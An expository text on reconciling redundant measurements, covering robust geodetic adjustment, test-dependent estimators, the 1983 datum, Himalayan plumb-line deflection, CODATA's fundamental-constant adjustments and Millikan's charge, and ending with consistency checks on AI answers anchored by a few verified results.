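The network with three ties to D illustrates the advantages and disadvantages of these methods. The table gives the error in the height of D, with k = 1.5 for Huber's method and no other errors in the network.

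| Fault | Least squares | Huber weights | Least absolute deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie from A 12 cm low | −6 cm | −3 cm | 0 |
| Tie from A 12 m low | −6 m | −3 cm | 0 |
| Ties from A and C both 12 cm low | −9 cm | −10.5 cm | −12 cm |

The larger a single blunder is, the further it can pull a least-squares height. Under Huber's method, the pull stops growing once the residual passes a set limit. Under least absolute deviations, the blunder has no effect if two sound ties outnumber the faulty one. But when most of the ties are faulty and agree with each other, more robust methods give worse results.

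Neither robust method helps when there are only two ties. In the original network, least absolute deviations leaves the height of D undetermined, and Huber's method can put it anywhere between 105.91 and 105.95 m.

Robust methods also lose some precision when there are no blunders. With many repeated readings of one quantity and normal errors, least absolute deviations gives the median, whose variance is 57 per cent larger than that of the mean. The variance from Huber's method with k = 1.5 is only about 4 per cent larger.

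Least absolute deviations normally leaves zero residuals on as many measurements as there are unknowns, so a zero residual does not mean that a measurement is good. Both methods judge a measurement by its residual, so an error in a line with r = 0 still passes straight into the result. A surveyor can use a robust adjustment to find suspect measurements, check them against the records, and then compute the final coordinates by least squares.

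### Estimates that depend on a test

After removing a measurement, surveyors have traditionally reported the uncertainty of the new adjustment as if they had planned to omit that measurement from the start, even though the data determined which adjustment they used. In the network with three ties, the test misses an error of 0.12 m in D–A about one time in six. When it does, the height of D is 6 cm too low on average, while its stated standard uncertainty is 1.4 cm. When the test detects the error, the crew usually removes the right line and the height is reliable. Neither adjustment's uncertainty accounts for both outcomes.

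Teunissen proposed in 2018 to treat the test and the adjustment as a single estimator. The possible sets of misclosures are divided into regions, one for each decision, such as "accept everything" or "line 4 is wrong". If x̂₀ is the result with no fault, x̂ᵢ the result after allowing for fault i, and pᵢ equals 1 when the misclosures fall in region i and 0 otherwise, the reported result is

x̄ = x̂₀p₀ + x̂₁p₁ + … + x̂ₖpₖ

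The error distribution of x̄ includes the effects of missed faults, false alarms and wrong diagnoses.

The best regions depend on the purpose of the survey. *Conceptual and probabilistic comparison of DIA-estimators for bias-known hypothesis testing* (Zaminpardaz and Teunissen, 2025) compares the traditional procedure with two others. One maximises the chance of a correct diagnosis, and the other maximises the chance of a result within a chosen distance of the truth. Mistaking one fault for another does little harm if both lead to nearly the same coordinates, so the most accurate procedure may allow such mistakes. A fourth procedure also aims for accuracy but keeps the traditional limit for accepting the network.

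One of the paper's examples is a levelling loop through three benchmarks and three new points. Two of the benchmarks have others close by, so the crew may have used the wrong one. The height difference between neighbouring benchmarks is known, so the crew knows how large the error would be but not whether it occurred. The paper assumes throughout that the size of each possible error is known, and assigns each possible fault a probability in advance, which a surveyor can seldom do with much confidence.

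When faults are rare, most of the traditional procedure's disadvantage comes from false alarms, because each one leads the surveyor to "correct" sound data. Reducing the false-alarm rate tenfold reduces the disadvantage about tenfold. The choice between diagnosis and accuracy matters most for errors that barely affect the misclosures but strongly affect the result. For example, if a fault shifts three repeated measurements by 1, 1 and 0.99 units, they still agree closely, but their mean is wrong by almost a full unit.

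In *DIA-Estimator and Multidimensional Model Misspecifications*, Ciuban, Teunissen and Tiberius (2026) apply the approach to several simultaneous errors in satellite positioning for drones. They simulate a receiver over an authorised flight area in the Netherlands and calculate the probability that its position error exceeds a safety limit. The distribution of position errors can have several peaks, which a single standard uncertainty cannot represent.

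### Validating the 1983 data

The National Geodetic Survey had to find blunders on a much larger scale when it prepared the 1983 datum. Almost none of its old survey records were machine-readable. Typists had to key in millions of numbers, so the data contained typing errors as well as the surveyors' mistakes.

The agency validated the data in three stages. In the first, it ran a minimally constrained adjustment of each of about 5,000 projects. These adjustments exposed keying errors and other blunders, and showed whether the observations connected all the stations. The agency dropped several hundred projects and added several hundred others, which left 4,997.

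It then rearranged the data into 843 geographical blocks of 300 to 500 stations each and adjusted every block separately. The block boundaries cut across the old projects, so this stage compared surveys that different parties had made in the same area and could reveal disagreements between neighbouring projects that were each internally consistent.

The third stage was the adjustment of the whole continent. Its first solution confirmed that the network was properly connected and revealed a few remaining problems, mostly in observations that crossed block boundaries. The agency made small corrections to the data after the first and second solutions.

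This order kept each search small. A keying error in a project of a few hundred observations affects a few neighbouring residuals, and an analyst can check the corresponding observations against the original record. It would have been much harder to trace among nearly 1.8 million observations, where other errors could mask it.

Planners had badly underestimated this work. A 1971 National Academy of Sciences report left building the database out of its budget, although the agency expected to need 200 staff-years to prepare and re-evaluate about two million old observations. A later estimate put the office work at $23 million for 250,000 points, or $92 a point. Office work ended up making up about three-quarters of the project's total cost, according to the National Geodetic Survey. The block adjustment accounted for less than a tenth of the total, so the rest of the office work, mostly preparing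 and checking data, cost at least six times as much.

NOAA still separates the search for blunders from the fit to existing control. Its *Constrained Adjustment Guidelines* (2018) place a minimally constrained horizontal adjustment before the constrained one.

### Latitudes near the Himalayas

Sometimes every measurement is sound and the misfit comes from the model. In the 1840s George Everest, who had directed the survey of India, compared two values for the difference in latitude between Kalianpur in central India and Kaliana, about 370 miles away near the northern mountains. Triangulation gave 5° 23′ 42.294″ and observations of the stars gave 5° 23′ 37.058″. The two values differ by 5.236 seconds, or about 160 m on the ground.

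In *On the Attraction of the Himalaya Mountains* (1855), John Henry Pratt, the Archdeacon of Calcutta, argued that the triangulation was not at fault. He pointed out that surveyors had measured a base about seven miles long at each end of the arc, and that the measured length of the northern base agreed to within 0.6 feet with the length they computed from the southern one. Pratt equated this difference with an error of only 0.006 seconds of latitude. That is too optimistic, because a scale error of the same proportion along the whole arc would come to about 0.3 seconds, though even that is only a seventeenth of the discrepancy.

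The astronomers' observations could also be accurate. Astronomical latitudes depend on the plumb line, and the calculation assumed that it hangs perpendicular to a smooth ellipsoid. The Himalayas pull the plumb line north, more strongly at Kaliana than at Kalianpur. The stronger pull at Kaliana reduces the astronomical difference in latitude between the two stations, as observed.

Everest had spread the discrepancy over the triangles. Pratt objected that this corrected the wrong measurements. A tilted vertical changes an astronomical latitude by the full angle of the tilt, but he calculated that it would alter the length of this nearly level arc by only about a tenth of a foot. An error of 5.236 seconds did not matter for a map of India, but it would change the Earth's flattening, as derived from the Indian arc and a northern one, by about a twenty-fifth.

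The mountains pulled in the right direction to explain the discrepancy in latitude, but Pratt also checked whether their pull was the right size. He divided the surface around each station into compartments, estimated the average height of the land in each and added up the attractions. By his calculation, the mountains should have reduced the difference in latitude by 15.885 seconds, three times the observed discrepancy. He could not find plausible changes to the heights that would remove the excess, so he suggested that the Indian arc curved more than the Earth's average.

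Within weeks, George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, offered a different explanation in *On the Computation of the Effect of the Attraction of Mountain-Masses* (1855). He considered a tableland 100 miles wide and two miles high on a crust ten miles thick. To hold it up, the rock would have to be strong enough to support a hanging column of itself 20 miles long, and no rock is that strong. Something below must therefore support the tableland. Airy proposed that the light crust projects downwards into denser material, just as a log that floats higher than the others in a raft also reaches deeper into the water.

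The light root replaces denser material, which reduces the attraction. Far from the mountains, the reduction almost cancels the pull of the land above. Close to the mountains, their visible part is much nearer than the root, so more of its pull remains. Airy's argument explains why Pratt's calculated effect was too large, but Airy did not know how deep the root went and could not predict the 5.236 seconds.

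On the next arc to the south, from Kalianpur to Damargida, the mountains should have made the triangulated difference in latitude larger than the astronomical one, but it was 3.791 seconds smaller. In *On the Deflection of the Plumb-Line in India* (1859), Pratt examined the effect of a deficiency of matter below the mountains. He also calculated the effect of the ocean to the south, which has less mass than land and therefore adds to the northward deflection. With mountains and ocean together, he expected differences of +13.11 and +3.82 seconds on the two arcs, but the observed differences were +5.236 and −3.791 seconds.

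Changing the assumed shape of the Earth could hide the problem. According to The Himalayan Club's *The Attraction of the Himalaya*, Everest first altered his ellipsoid to reduce the deviations and attributed what remained to the mountains. Two arcs are just enough to determine an ellipse, so Everest could also fit one to both exactly. That ellipse had a flattening of 1/192, while arcs from around the world gave about 1/300. The exact fit was no evidence for the ellipse, because there were no redundant measurements to test it.

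In *On the Indian Arc of Meridian* (1861), Pratt withdrew his explanation based on curvature and concluded that the discrepancies came entirely from local attraction, including hidden variations of density in the crust. These density variations would have to offset about 8 seconds on each arc to reconcile his calculation with the observations.

Data snooping would have given a misleading answer here. If we fit the triangulation to the three astronomical latitudes with equal weights, the residuals are about 3.0 seconds at Kalianpur, 2.2 at Kaliana and 0.8 at Damargida. Removing Kalianpur, the middle station, would reduce the remaining disagreement to 1.4 seconds. But the surveyors had chosen all three stations with great care, and repeating the observation at Kalianpur would have given the same latitude, because the plumb line would still have been tilted. The test could only have singled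 out one of the observations as bad, because it allowed for no other kind of fault.

Geodesists corrected this by adding the tilt of the vertical to the model and determining it from other evidence. For the 1983 datum, the National Geodetic Survey calculated the tilt at all 193,241 control points where surveyors had set up instruments. It used about 1.4 million gravity measurements and direct astronomical observations of the tilt at 5,000 places.

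## Reconciling the fundamental constants

The fundamental constants of physics form a network much like a survey. Most experiments measure a combination of several constants, so physicists solve for them together, with the same least-squares equations that surveyors use. Mohr and Taylor, in *Adjusting the values of the fundamental constants*, note that the best value of even a single constant may depend on an indirect chain of seemingly unrelated measurements.

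The American physicist Raymond Birge began reconciling the fundamental constants in 1929. A task group of CODATA, the data committee of the International Science Council, made its first adjustment in 1973 and has made one every four years since 1998. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2022 adjustment, which used data available by the end of that year.

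### Three routes to the fine-structure constant

The fine-structure constant, α, is a pure number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. One way to determine it starts with measuring the recoil of an atom. When an atom of mass m absorbs a photon of wavelength λ, its velocity changes by h/(mλ), where h is the Planck constant. For a rubidium atom and near-infrared light, the change is about 6 mm per second. Experimenters transfer the momentum of many photons to the atoms and measure the change in velocity with an interferometer to obtain h/m.

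The link to α comes from the Rydberg constant R∞, which sets the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits. Theory gives R∞ = α²mₑc/2h, where mₑ is the mass of the electron and c the speed of light. Rearranging this gives h/mₑ = cα²/2R∞. Multiplying by the ratio of the electron's mass to the mass of an atom X then gives

h/m(X) = [Aᵣ(e)/Aᵣ(X)] · cα²/(2R∞)

Aᵣ is a relative atomic mass, which takes one-twelfth of the mass of a carbon-12 atom as its unit. The speed of light is exact by definition, so the measured ratio ties together four unknowns: α, R∞ and the two relative masses. In logarithms the equation is linear. If q stands for h/m(X), small relative errors combine as

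dα/α = ½[dq/q + dR∞/R∞ + dAᵣ(X)/Aᵣ(X) − dAᵣ(e)/Aᵣ(e)]

For a rubidium experiment in Paris, the relative uncertainties of these four quantities are about 140, 1, 75 and 18 parts in 10¹². The root of the sum of their squares is 160, and the relative uncertainty of α is half that, or 80 parts in 10¹². A group at Berkeley did a similar experiment with caesium.

The third route uses the magnetism of the electron, which is about 0.116 per cent stronger than the simplest relativistic theory predicts. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, gives this excess as a series:

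aₑ = 0.5(α/π) − 0.328(α/π)² + 1.181(α/π)³ − 1.91(α/π)⁴ + 6.08(α/π)⁵ + smaller terms

A group at Northwestern University measured aₑ to 110 parts in 10¹² using single electrons in a magnetic trap. Physicists then find the α for which the series gives the measured value. Two teams computed the series' fifth coefficient numerically and got 5.86 and 6.74, which differ by 4.8 times their combined uncertainty. Using one value instead of the other changes α by about 50 parts in 10¹², half the uncertainty of the measurement.

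The table gives the results as 1/α, with the standard uncertainty of the last digits in brackets.

| Route | Laboratory | 1/α |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium recoil | Berkeley | 137.035999046(27) |
| Rubidium recoil | Paris | 137.035999206(11) |
| Electron magnetism | Northwestern | 137.035999166(15) |

All three values agree to about one part in a billion, but their stated uncertainties are much smaller. The rubidium and electron values differ by 2.2 times their combined uncertainty, the caesium and electron values by 3.9 times, and the two recoil values (rubidium and caesium) by 5.5 times.

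An error in quantum electrodynamics would shift the electron value but hardly affect the two recoil values. A flaw common to atom interferometers could shift both recoil values together. The recoil values are further from each other than either is from the electron value, so at least one of the recoil experiments probably has an error that the other does not share.

### From 109.6 to 44.2

The 2022 adjustment had 133 input data and 79 unknowns, which CODATA calls adjusted constants, so its redundancy was 54. Where a theoretical formula is uncertain, the task group adds an unknown correction to it and includes zero among the input data as the correction's "measured" value, with the estimated uncertainty of the theory. The correction then behaves like a weighted anchor in a survey.

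With the uncertainties as stated, chi-squared was 109.6. If the uncertainties were right, a value this high would occur by chance about once in 100,000 adjustments. Eight data had residuals of more than twice their uncertainty, ranging from 2.3 times to 4.7 times for the caesium recoil. The squares of these eight ratios add up to 78, about 70 per cent of chi-squared.

The Birge ratio expresses this misfit as a single number:

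R_B = √(χ²/ν)

where ν is the redundancy. For the 2022 data it was √(109.6/54) = 1.42, so the data scattered as if their uncertainties were 42 per cent larger than stated. The levelling crew's factor of 2.6 is the same quantity.

The task group multiplied the uncertainties in two groups of data by separate factors, large enough to bring every residual down to at most twice its uncertainty. Multiplying every uncertainty by 1.42 would have made the ratio 1, but the largest residual would still have been 3.3 times its uncertainty, and dozens of data that fitted well would have become less certain for no reason.

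| Data | Number | Largest residual before | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and deuterium frequencies, with corrections to their theory | 54 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Atoms and ions with a muon in place of an electron | 6 | 2 or less | 1.7 |
| Data that determine α | 6 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| All other data | 67 | 2 or less | none |

Chi-squared fell to 44.2 and the Birge ratio to √(44.2/54) = 0.90. A value of at least 44.2 would occur by chance 83 per cent of the time. The task group chose the factors to produce this good fit, so it is not evidence that the data are sound.

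CODATA's limit of 2 is more lenient than it looks, because the task group divides each residual by the uncertainty of the measurement, whereas Baarda divided by the standard deviation of the residual, which is smaller. The difference matters most for a measurement with a lot of weight. In a simple weighted mean of the three values of 1/α, the rubidium value has 59 per cent of the weight. Its residual is 2.6 times its uncertainty, but it scores 4.0 on Baarda's scale. The caesium value scores 5.1 on that scale and the electron value 1.0.

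### What expansion assumes and hides

Applying one factor to a whole group assumes that everyone in the group understated their uncertainty in the same proportion. According to an article in Europhysics News (1987), a single factor is acceptable when the stated uncertainties have only relative meaning, or when the systematic errors of all the data are roughly similar, but it is hard to justify for data from unrelated sources. Using a separate factor for each group partly answers this objection, but the assumption remains within each group.

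The weighted mean of the three values of 1/α is 137.035999178, with an uncertainty of 8 in the last digits. The factor of 2.5 increases the uncertainty to 21 but does not change the mean. The Particle Data Group (2025), whose tables particle physicists use, quoted the same mean with the smaller uncertainty, so the published uncertainties differ by a factor of 2.6.

Even the larger figure may be too small, because the Birge ratio for these three values alone is 3.9, which would give an uncertainty of 33. But if the caesium experiment is wrong, the other two give 137.035999192(9), well within CODATA's range. The expanded uncertainty covers that possibility, but the average would then include a faulty measurement, and the two good ones would look less precise than they are.

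Six hydrogen transition frequencies led the task group to multiply the uncertainties of 60 data by 1.7, including those that determine the Rydberg constant and the radius of the proton. The worst of the six, a result from Colorado State University, set the size of the factor, because dividing its normalized residual of 3.4 by 1.7 reduces it to 2. Yet none of the six contributes more than 2 per cent to its own adjusted value, and four contribute less than 0.1 per cent. Their redundancy numbers are close to 1, so they serve almost entirely as checks. Mohr and colleagues call the situation problematic and ask for new measurements of the six transitions.

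Expanding the uncertainties can also make a conflict look milder. Measurements of ordinary hydrogen and deuterium give a proton radius of 0.853 femtometres (10⁻¹⁵ m), with an uncertainty of about 0.004. Measurements of atoms in which a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, orbits the nucleus give 0.8406, with an uncertainty of 0.0007. The two values differ by 2.8 times their combined uncertainty, but both uncertainties have been multiplied by 1.7. Without that expansion, the difference would be nearly five times the combined uncertainty. The task group left out a third source of data, the scattering of electrons off protons, because specialists do not agree on how to analyse it.

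*Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) describes a 1970 conference where physicists argued about this kind of caution. At the time, adjusters usually dealt with conflicting results by rejecting data. The astrophysicist Peter Bender objected that the final uncertainty didn't account for the possibility that they had rejected the wrong data. When two results conflict, he said, the first may be wrong, the second may be wrong, or both uncertainties may be too small. He wanted adjusters to give each explanation a probability and average the outcomes.

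Bender's method gives 137.035999182(21) if we assign a probability of 60 per cent to an error in the caesium value, 10 per cent to an error in the rubidium value and 30 per cent to CODATA's assumption that all the uncertainties are too small. The uncertainty is the same as CODATA's, but it depends on probabilities that we made up.

Barry Taylor, who had led a major adjustment in 1969, called expanding the uncertainties an admission of defeat because it makes quantities look less well known than they are. He thought the recommended values were the least important product of an adjustment, and that its main use was to force a critical review and expose mistakes. For that purpose, he preferred values with small uncertainties, even if they might prove wrong, to safer values with larger ones. E. Richard Cohen and Jesse DuMond had made a similar point in 1965, warning that an exaggerated uncertainty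 can hide a discrepancy that would have led to a discovery.

Taylor is also an author of the 2022 adjustment, which expands the uncertainties of half its data. Its report lists the original residuals beside the expansion factors, so specialists can still see the conflicts, but the table of recommended values doesn't show them.

### Gravity and the muon

No equation in the adjustment connects the gravitational constant G to any other constant, so the task group calculates it separately, as a weighted mean of 16 measurements. These measurements disagree, and the two largest residuals were 7.75 and 6.8 times their uncertainties. To bring every residual within twice its uncertainty, the task group multiplied all the uncertainties by 3.9. Chi-squared was then 12.9 for a redundancy of 15, which implies that before the multiplication it was about 196, with a Birge ratio of 3.6.

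The result for G is 6.67430(15) × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², with an uncertainty of 22 parts in a million. Without the expansion, the uncertainty would have been about 6 parts in a million. In 2018 one Chinese laboratory published two measurements, made with different techniques, that differ by 2.7 times their combined uncertainty. Physicists cannot compare entirely different phenomena to check G, as they can for α, so they can only measure the same attraction again with other apparatus and look for the fault. One team tested whether stray magnetic fields could explain two of the outlying values and concluded that this was unlikely.

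The task group based its recommended value for the muon's magnetism on measurements alone. Two experiments, at Brookhaven and Fermilab, agreed with each other, but their average was 4.2 combined uncertainties above the theoretical prediction. The task group left out the prediction because the gap might have come from unknown particles or from a mistake in the calculation. A weighted mean of theory and experiment would have moved the recommended value by nearly three times the experimental uncertainty, to a value that agreed with neither.

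Later results have favoured this choice. In August 2023, Fermilab published a result combining three periods of measurement. It agreed very well with the one CODATA had used and had less than half the uncertainty. In 2025 the theorists revised their prediction using numerical simulations of the strong nuclear force, and it no longer disagreed significantly with the measurements.

### An error that moved the table

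Between the 2018 and 2022 adjustments, α fell by 4.5 times its 2018 uncertainty. Mohr and colleagues attribute most of this drop to the Paris group's 2020 measurement of h/m for rubidium, which replaced the group's 2011 result. The new ratio was smaller by about 3 parts in 10⁹, or 2.4 combined uncertainties.

While rebuilding the experiment, the group found systematic effects that it had not recognised before. The subtlest concerned the momentum of a photon in a distorted light beam. The light also varied in intensity across the expanding cloud of atoms, and the frequency ramp that compensated for gravity needed a correction. The group thinks these effects could explain the difference, but it could not correct the old result because it could not determine how large they had been in 2011. CODATA therefore replaced the old result with the new one.

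A shift of 3 parts in 10⁹ in h/m shifts α by 1.5 parts in 10⁹. This implies that the 2011 measurement gave 1/α near 137.035999000, with an uncertainty of about 80 in the last digits, which agrees with the caesium result of 137.035999046(27). Before 2020, the two recoil experiments appeared to confirm each other, but the rubidium value was too uncertain to test the agreement strictly, and it later moved away from the caesium value.

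α fell by about 7 parts in 10¹⁰, and every constant computed from it changed too, just as every height in a levelling network moves with its anchor. The electron's mass is proportional to 1/α², so it rose by twice that proportion. The Thomson cross-section, which measures how strongly electrons scatter light, is proportional to α⁶, so it fell by six times that proportion. Of 43 other constants that the task group compared between the two adjustments, 15 moved because α did, most of them by about 4.5 times their old uncertainties.

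The Particle Data Group (2026) still cited the 2022 adjustment in its June table. Some of the adjustment's values are already in question. For example, a 2023 measurement of the mass of the helium-4 nucleus differs from the 2022 value by three times their combined uncertainty.

### Constants fixed by definition

The speed of light has had an exact value since 1983. Four more constants have had exact values since 20 May 2019: the Planck constant h, the elementary charge e, the Boltzmann constant k, which relates temperature to energy, and the Avogadro constant N_A, the number of particles in a mole. These five values are exact because they define units, so no measurement could show them to be false.

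The Planck constant, h, has the unit kg m²/s. Other definitions already fix the metre and the second, so assigning a number to h defines the kilogram. A number 1 per cent larger would have made the kilogram 1 per cent smaller without causing any two experiments to disagree. In the same way, the values assigned to e, k and N_A define the ampere, the kelvin and the mole. The International System's seven defining constants for its seven base units act as a minimal constraint, since they supply only what measurements cannot.

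The choice of numbers still mattered in practice. The task group made a special adjustment in 2017, and the new definitions used its values so that the new kilogram would match the old one as closely as measurement allowed. Geodesists do much the same when they fit a free network to its old coordinates.

Fixing one quantity too many would have caused a conflict. Under the old system, the magnetic constant μ₀ was exactly 4π × 10⁻⁷ N/A². Theory gives

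μ₀ = 2hα/(e²c)

Because h, e and c are exact, μ₀ depends on the measured value of α. The mass of a mole of carbon-12, previously exactly 12 grams, also became a measured quantity. The table shows how far each has since differed from its old exact value, in parts in 10¹¹.

| Adjustment | μ₀ | Molar mass of carbon-12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | +20 ± 23 | +37 ± 45 |
| 2018 | +55 ± 15 | −35 ± 30 |
| 2022 | −13 ± 16 | +105 ± 31 |

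Both changed sign between 2018 and 2022, mainly because the recommended value of α changed. If μ₀ had stayed exact along with h, e and c, the equation would have fixed α as well, and every accurate measurement of α would have conflicted with the definitions.

Choosing units cannot fix the value of the fine-structure constant α, because α is a pure number and has the same value in any system of units. In this way it is like the shape of a triangulation, which stays the same whatever datum the surveyor chooses. If physicists had declared the 2018 value of α exact, the new rubidium measurement would have left a permanent misfit, because no change of units could have removed it.

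### Millikan and the viscosity of air

The best-known wrong anchor in physics was a measured one. Robert Millikan determined the charge of the electron from tiny drops of oil. A drop of radius a falls through air at a steady speed v₁ when its weight, less buoyancy, equals the drag:

(4/3)πa³(σ − ρ)g = 6πηav₁

Here σ and ρ are the densities of oil and air, g is the acceleration of gravity and η is the viscosity of air. The equation gives the radius, which is too small to measure accurately through a microscope. Millikan then switched on an electric field of strength F, which drove the drop upwards at speed v₂. The charge q on the drop satisfies

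qF = 6πηa(v₁ + v₂)

The charges on different drops are whole multiples of one unit, e. Since a drop's calculated radius a is proportional to √η, where η is the viscosity of air, its calculated charge is proportional to η^(3/2). If the value used for the viscosity is 0.4 per cent too low, every charge comes out 0.6 per cent too low. Measuring more drops does not reduce this error, because the calculation uses the same η for every drop.

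In *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant* (1913), Millikan expected any appreciable error to lie in the constants of his formula, because his drops agreed so well with one another. He had spent about three years having those constants remeasured, but the new value for the viscosity of air was still wrong. According to NIST, the American standards institute, his viscosity value depended almost entirely on a measurement by one of his students, who had made a subtle experimental error.

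The evidence against it came from physicists who measured X-ray wavelengths with ruled gratings, used those wavelengths to find the spacing of atoms in crystals, and calculated the Avogadro constant from the spacing. Dividing the charge that releases one mole of a substance in electrolysis by this constant gives e without using the viscosity of air. The table uses published values collected by SciPython. Its last column shows each value's difference from today's exact value, 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, divided by the uncertainty stated at the time.

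| Source | Method | e (10⁻¹⁹ C) | Stated uncertainty | Error ÷ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan, 1913 | Oil drops | 1.592 | 0.003 | 3.4 |
| Wadlund, 1928 | X-rays | 1.5924 | 0.0023 | 4.3 |
| Birge, 1929 | Review | 1.5911 | 0.0016 | 6.9 |
| Bearden, 1931 | X-rays | 1.6031 | 0.0010 | 0.9 |
| Kellström, 1936 | Oil drops | 1.6071 | 0.0037 | 1.3 |
| DuMond and Cohen, 1951 | Adjustment | 1.60185 | 0.000023 | 14 |

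Wadlund's X-ray value matched Millikan's to four digits, but later X-ray measurements did not. The figures alone do not show whether the match was a coincidence or whether Wadlund stopped looking for errors once he had the expected answer.

The meaning of the discrepancy was unclear for several years. A 1935 review, quoted by DavePhD in a post on a question-and-answer site, pointed out that the two values of e were almost exactly in the ratio 136 to 137 and called this ratio "possibly significant", since 137 also appears in α. In the later 1930s physicists traced the discrepancy to an incorrect value for the viscosity of air. With the correct value, Millikan's data gave a charge that agreed with the X-ray result.

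### Six methods that agreed

In 1929, Birge determined the constants one at a time. He settled the speed of light first, held it fixed while he determined the next constant, and so on. An error in an early constant therefore passed into the later ones, just as errors in old arcs passed into new ones when American surveyors fitted each new arc to the old. In 1932, he switched to treating the constants simultaneously.

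Birge had six methods of determining the Planck constant, and Grégis shows that their results agreed well. The weighted mean was 6.547 × 10⁻²⁷ erg seconds, with a probable error of 0.008 × 10⁻²⁷. The exact value today is 6.62607015 × 10⁻²⁷ erg seconds, so Birge's value was 1.2 per cent too low, a difference of about ten times his probable error.

All six methods used the charge of the electron. One of them obtained h from the Rydberg constant through the formula

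R∞ = 2π²e⁵ / [h³c²(e/m)]

where e/m is the electron's ratio of charge to mass, which other experiments had measured. This makes h proportional to e^(5/3). Birge's value of e was 0.69 per cent too low, which should have made h 1.15 per cent too low, or 6.550. Birge got 6.547, so the charge explains almost the whole error.

Another method measured the voltage needed to ionise mercury vapour and gave an h proportional to e itself. The same wrong charge should have led to 6.580. The two methods should therefore have disagreed by 0.030, and with more accurate data this gap could have shown that e was wrong. But the probable errors of the two results were 0.011 and 0.015, and random errors happened to bring the results closer together, to 6.547 and 6.560.

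The Birge ratio for such data would not have revealed the error. Expansion factors are based on disagreement among the data, so they do not account for an error that all the data share. DuMond wrote in 1965 that consistency is the only test the physical sciences have. Birge's six methods show how weak this test can be when the methods share a starting point. The X-ray measurements of e were a much better check because they did not depend on the viscosity of air.

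### How often stated uncertainties were too small

In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined past measurements and recommended values of the constants. They defined a surprise index, the share of cases in which a newer value lies more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the old one. If the old uncertainties were right and the errors normally distributed, about 2 per cent of accurate new values should lie that far away. Grégis quotes their conclusion that reported uncertainties were consistently biased towards underestimating the actual errors, and that overconfidence was the most common problem.

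SciPython lists 18 values of the elementary charge e published from 1913 to 1965, and six differ from today's value by more than 2.3 times their stated uncertainty. Some of the stated uncertainties are probable errors, which are smaller than standard deviations. If all 18 were probable errors, converting them to standard deviations would reduce the count to four, still more than a fifth. The list is not a random sample and several entries rely on the same data, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

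Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, observed that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the stated errors. One cause was that laboratories often estimated their errors from the scatter of their own repeated observations, which leaves out systematic errors.

Selection is another cause. Taylor and two colleagues warned in 1969 that adjusters discard most of the inconsistent data, so the remaining values agree more closely than they should. The adjustment then reduces the uncertainties further by combining those values. DuMond and Cohen's 1951 value for e was much closer to the truth than Millikan's, but its error was 14 times its stated uncertainty.

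Experimenters may also search harder for mistakes when a result looks wrong than when it matches earlier work. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value about 17 km/s too low, although the figure Birge had adopted in 1929, from Albert Michelson's experiments, was only 3.5 km/s too high. Physicists call this convergence the bandwagon effect. It resembles remeasuring an angle until its triangle closes.

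Mohr and colleagues recommend measuring the same quantity by a different method in a different laboratory, and complain that too often a quantity has only one input datum. Such a datum has a redundancy number of zero, so even a large error in it would leave no residual.

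## Checking AI outputs from a few verified answers

Even when people can verify only a few of an AI system's answers, the answers may be related to one another. One may contradict another or follow from it, or several may be separate attempts at the same problem. In surveying terms, each answer is a point in a network, each relation is a line between points, and each verified answer is a fixed point.

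The link to geodesy is only an analogy, since AI researchers developed their methods separately. An appendix to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) does trace the word "benchmark" to marks that surveyors put on buildings. It contrasts surveyors, who want to know the shape of the whole landscape, with AI benchmarks, which record how far anyone has got along one trail. That comparison is about the quality of measurement, not triangulation.

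### Answers, relations and anchors

In levelling, the surveyor measures height differences between points and solves for the heights. In many checks on AI, the relation between answers is instead exact, because it follows from logic, and the answers are the uncertain measurements. The angles of a triangle are similar, since each is measured with some error but the three should add up to 180°.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.7 to its opposite. The two should add up to 1, so the misclosure is 0.2. If the forecasts are equally reliable, least squares subtracts 0.1 from each, leaving 0.4 and 0.6. These are consistent, but both could be far from the truth.

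| Relation | What should hold | Exact or noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | Exact |
| Implication | If P implies Q, then Q is at least as probable as P | Exact |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Exact |
| Rival answers | At most one of several different answers is correct | Exact if the question has only one answer |
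| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same answer | Exact only if the meaning is the same |
| Comparison | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, then X is better than Z | Noisy, and assumes a single scale of quality |
| Separate derivations | Different attempts reach the same answer | Noisy |

A noisy relation needs a weight. *BeliefBank* (2021) gave each of a model's answers a penalty for changing it, based on the model's confidence, and each relation a penalty for breaking it. A solver then searched for the true/false values with the smallest total penalty. Suppose a model assigns 90 per cent confidence to "a poodle is a dog" and 60 per cent to "a poodle is not an animal". Given a strong rule that dogs are animals, the solver changes the second answer. If the confidences were swapped, it would conclude that a poodle is not a dog.

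The relations may also come from a model. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), a second model estimates which answers are compatible. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) queries the answering model itself on whether each rule holds and assigns the rule a confidence. If one model supplies both the answers and the rules, the same misconception can affect both and leave no misclosure.

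### Four claims about a number

Suppose an AI system judges four claims about a whole number N that is laborious to calculate:

- A: N is even.
- B: N is odd.
- C: N + 1 is even.
- D: N² is odd.

B, C and D must all have the same truth value, and A must have the opposite one. If x is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and r is +1 for "same" and −1 for "opposite", every relation has the form

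xᵢxⱼ = rᵢⱼ

The system answers that A is true, B and C are false, and D is true. D conflicts with each of the other three. Changing D to false removes every conflict, but so does keeping D and changing A, B and C. The first correction changes fewer answers, so a solver that weights all four equally will choose it.

Flipping every answer never breaks a relation of this kind, because (−xᵢ)(−xⱼ) = xᵢxⱼ. More "same" and "opposite" relations therefore cannot determine which of the two consistent sets is true, just as more angles cannot determine the size of a triangulation. One verified answer is enough to decide between the two sets. If someone proves that N is odd, then B, C and D are true, A is false, and the three answers that agreed with one another were all wrong.

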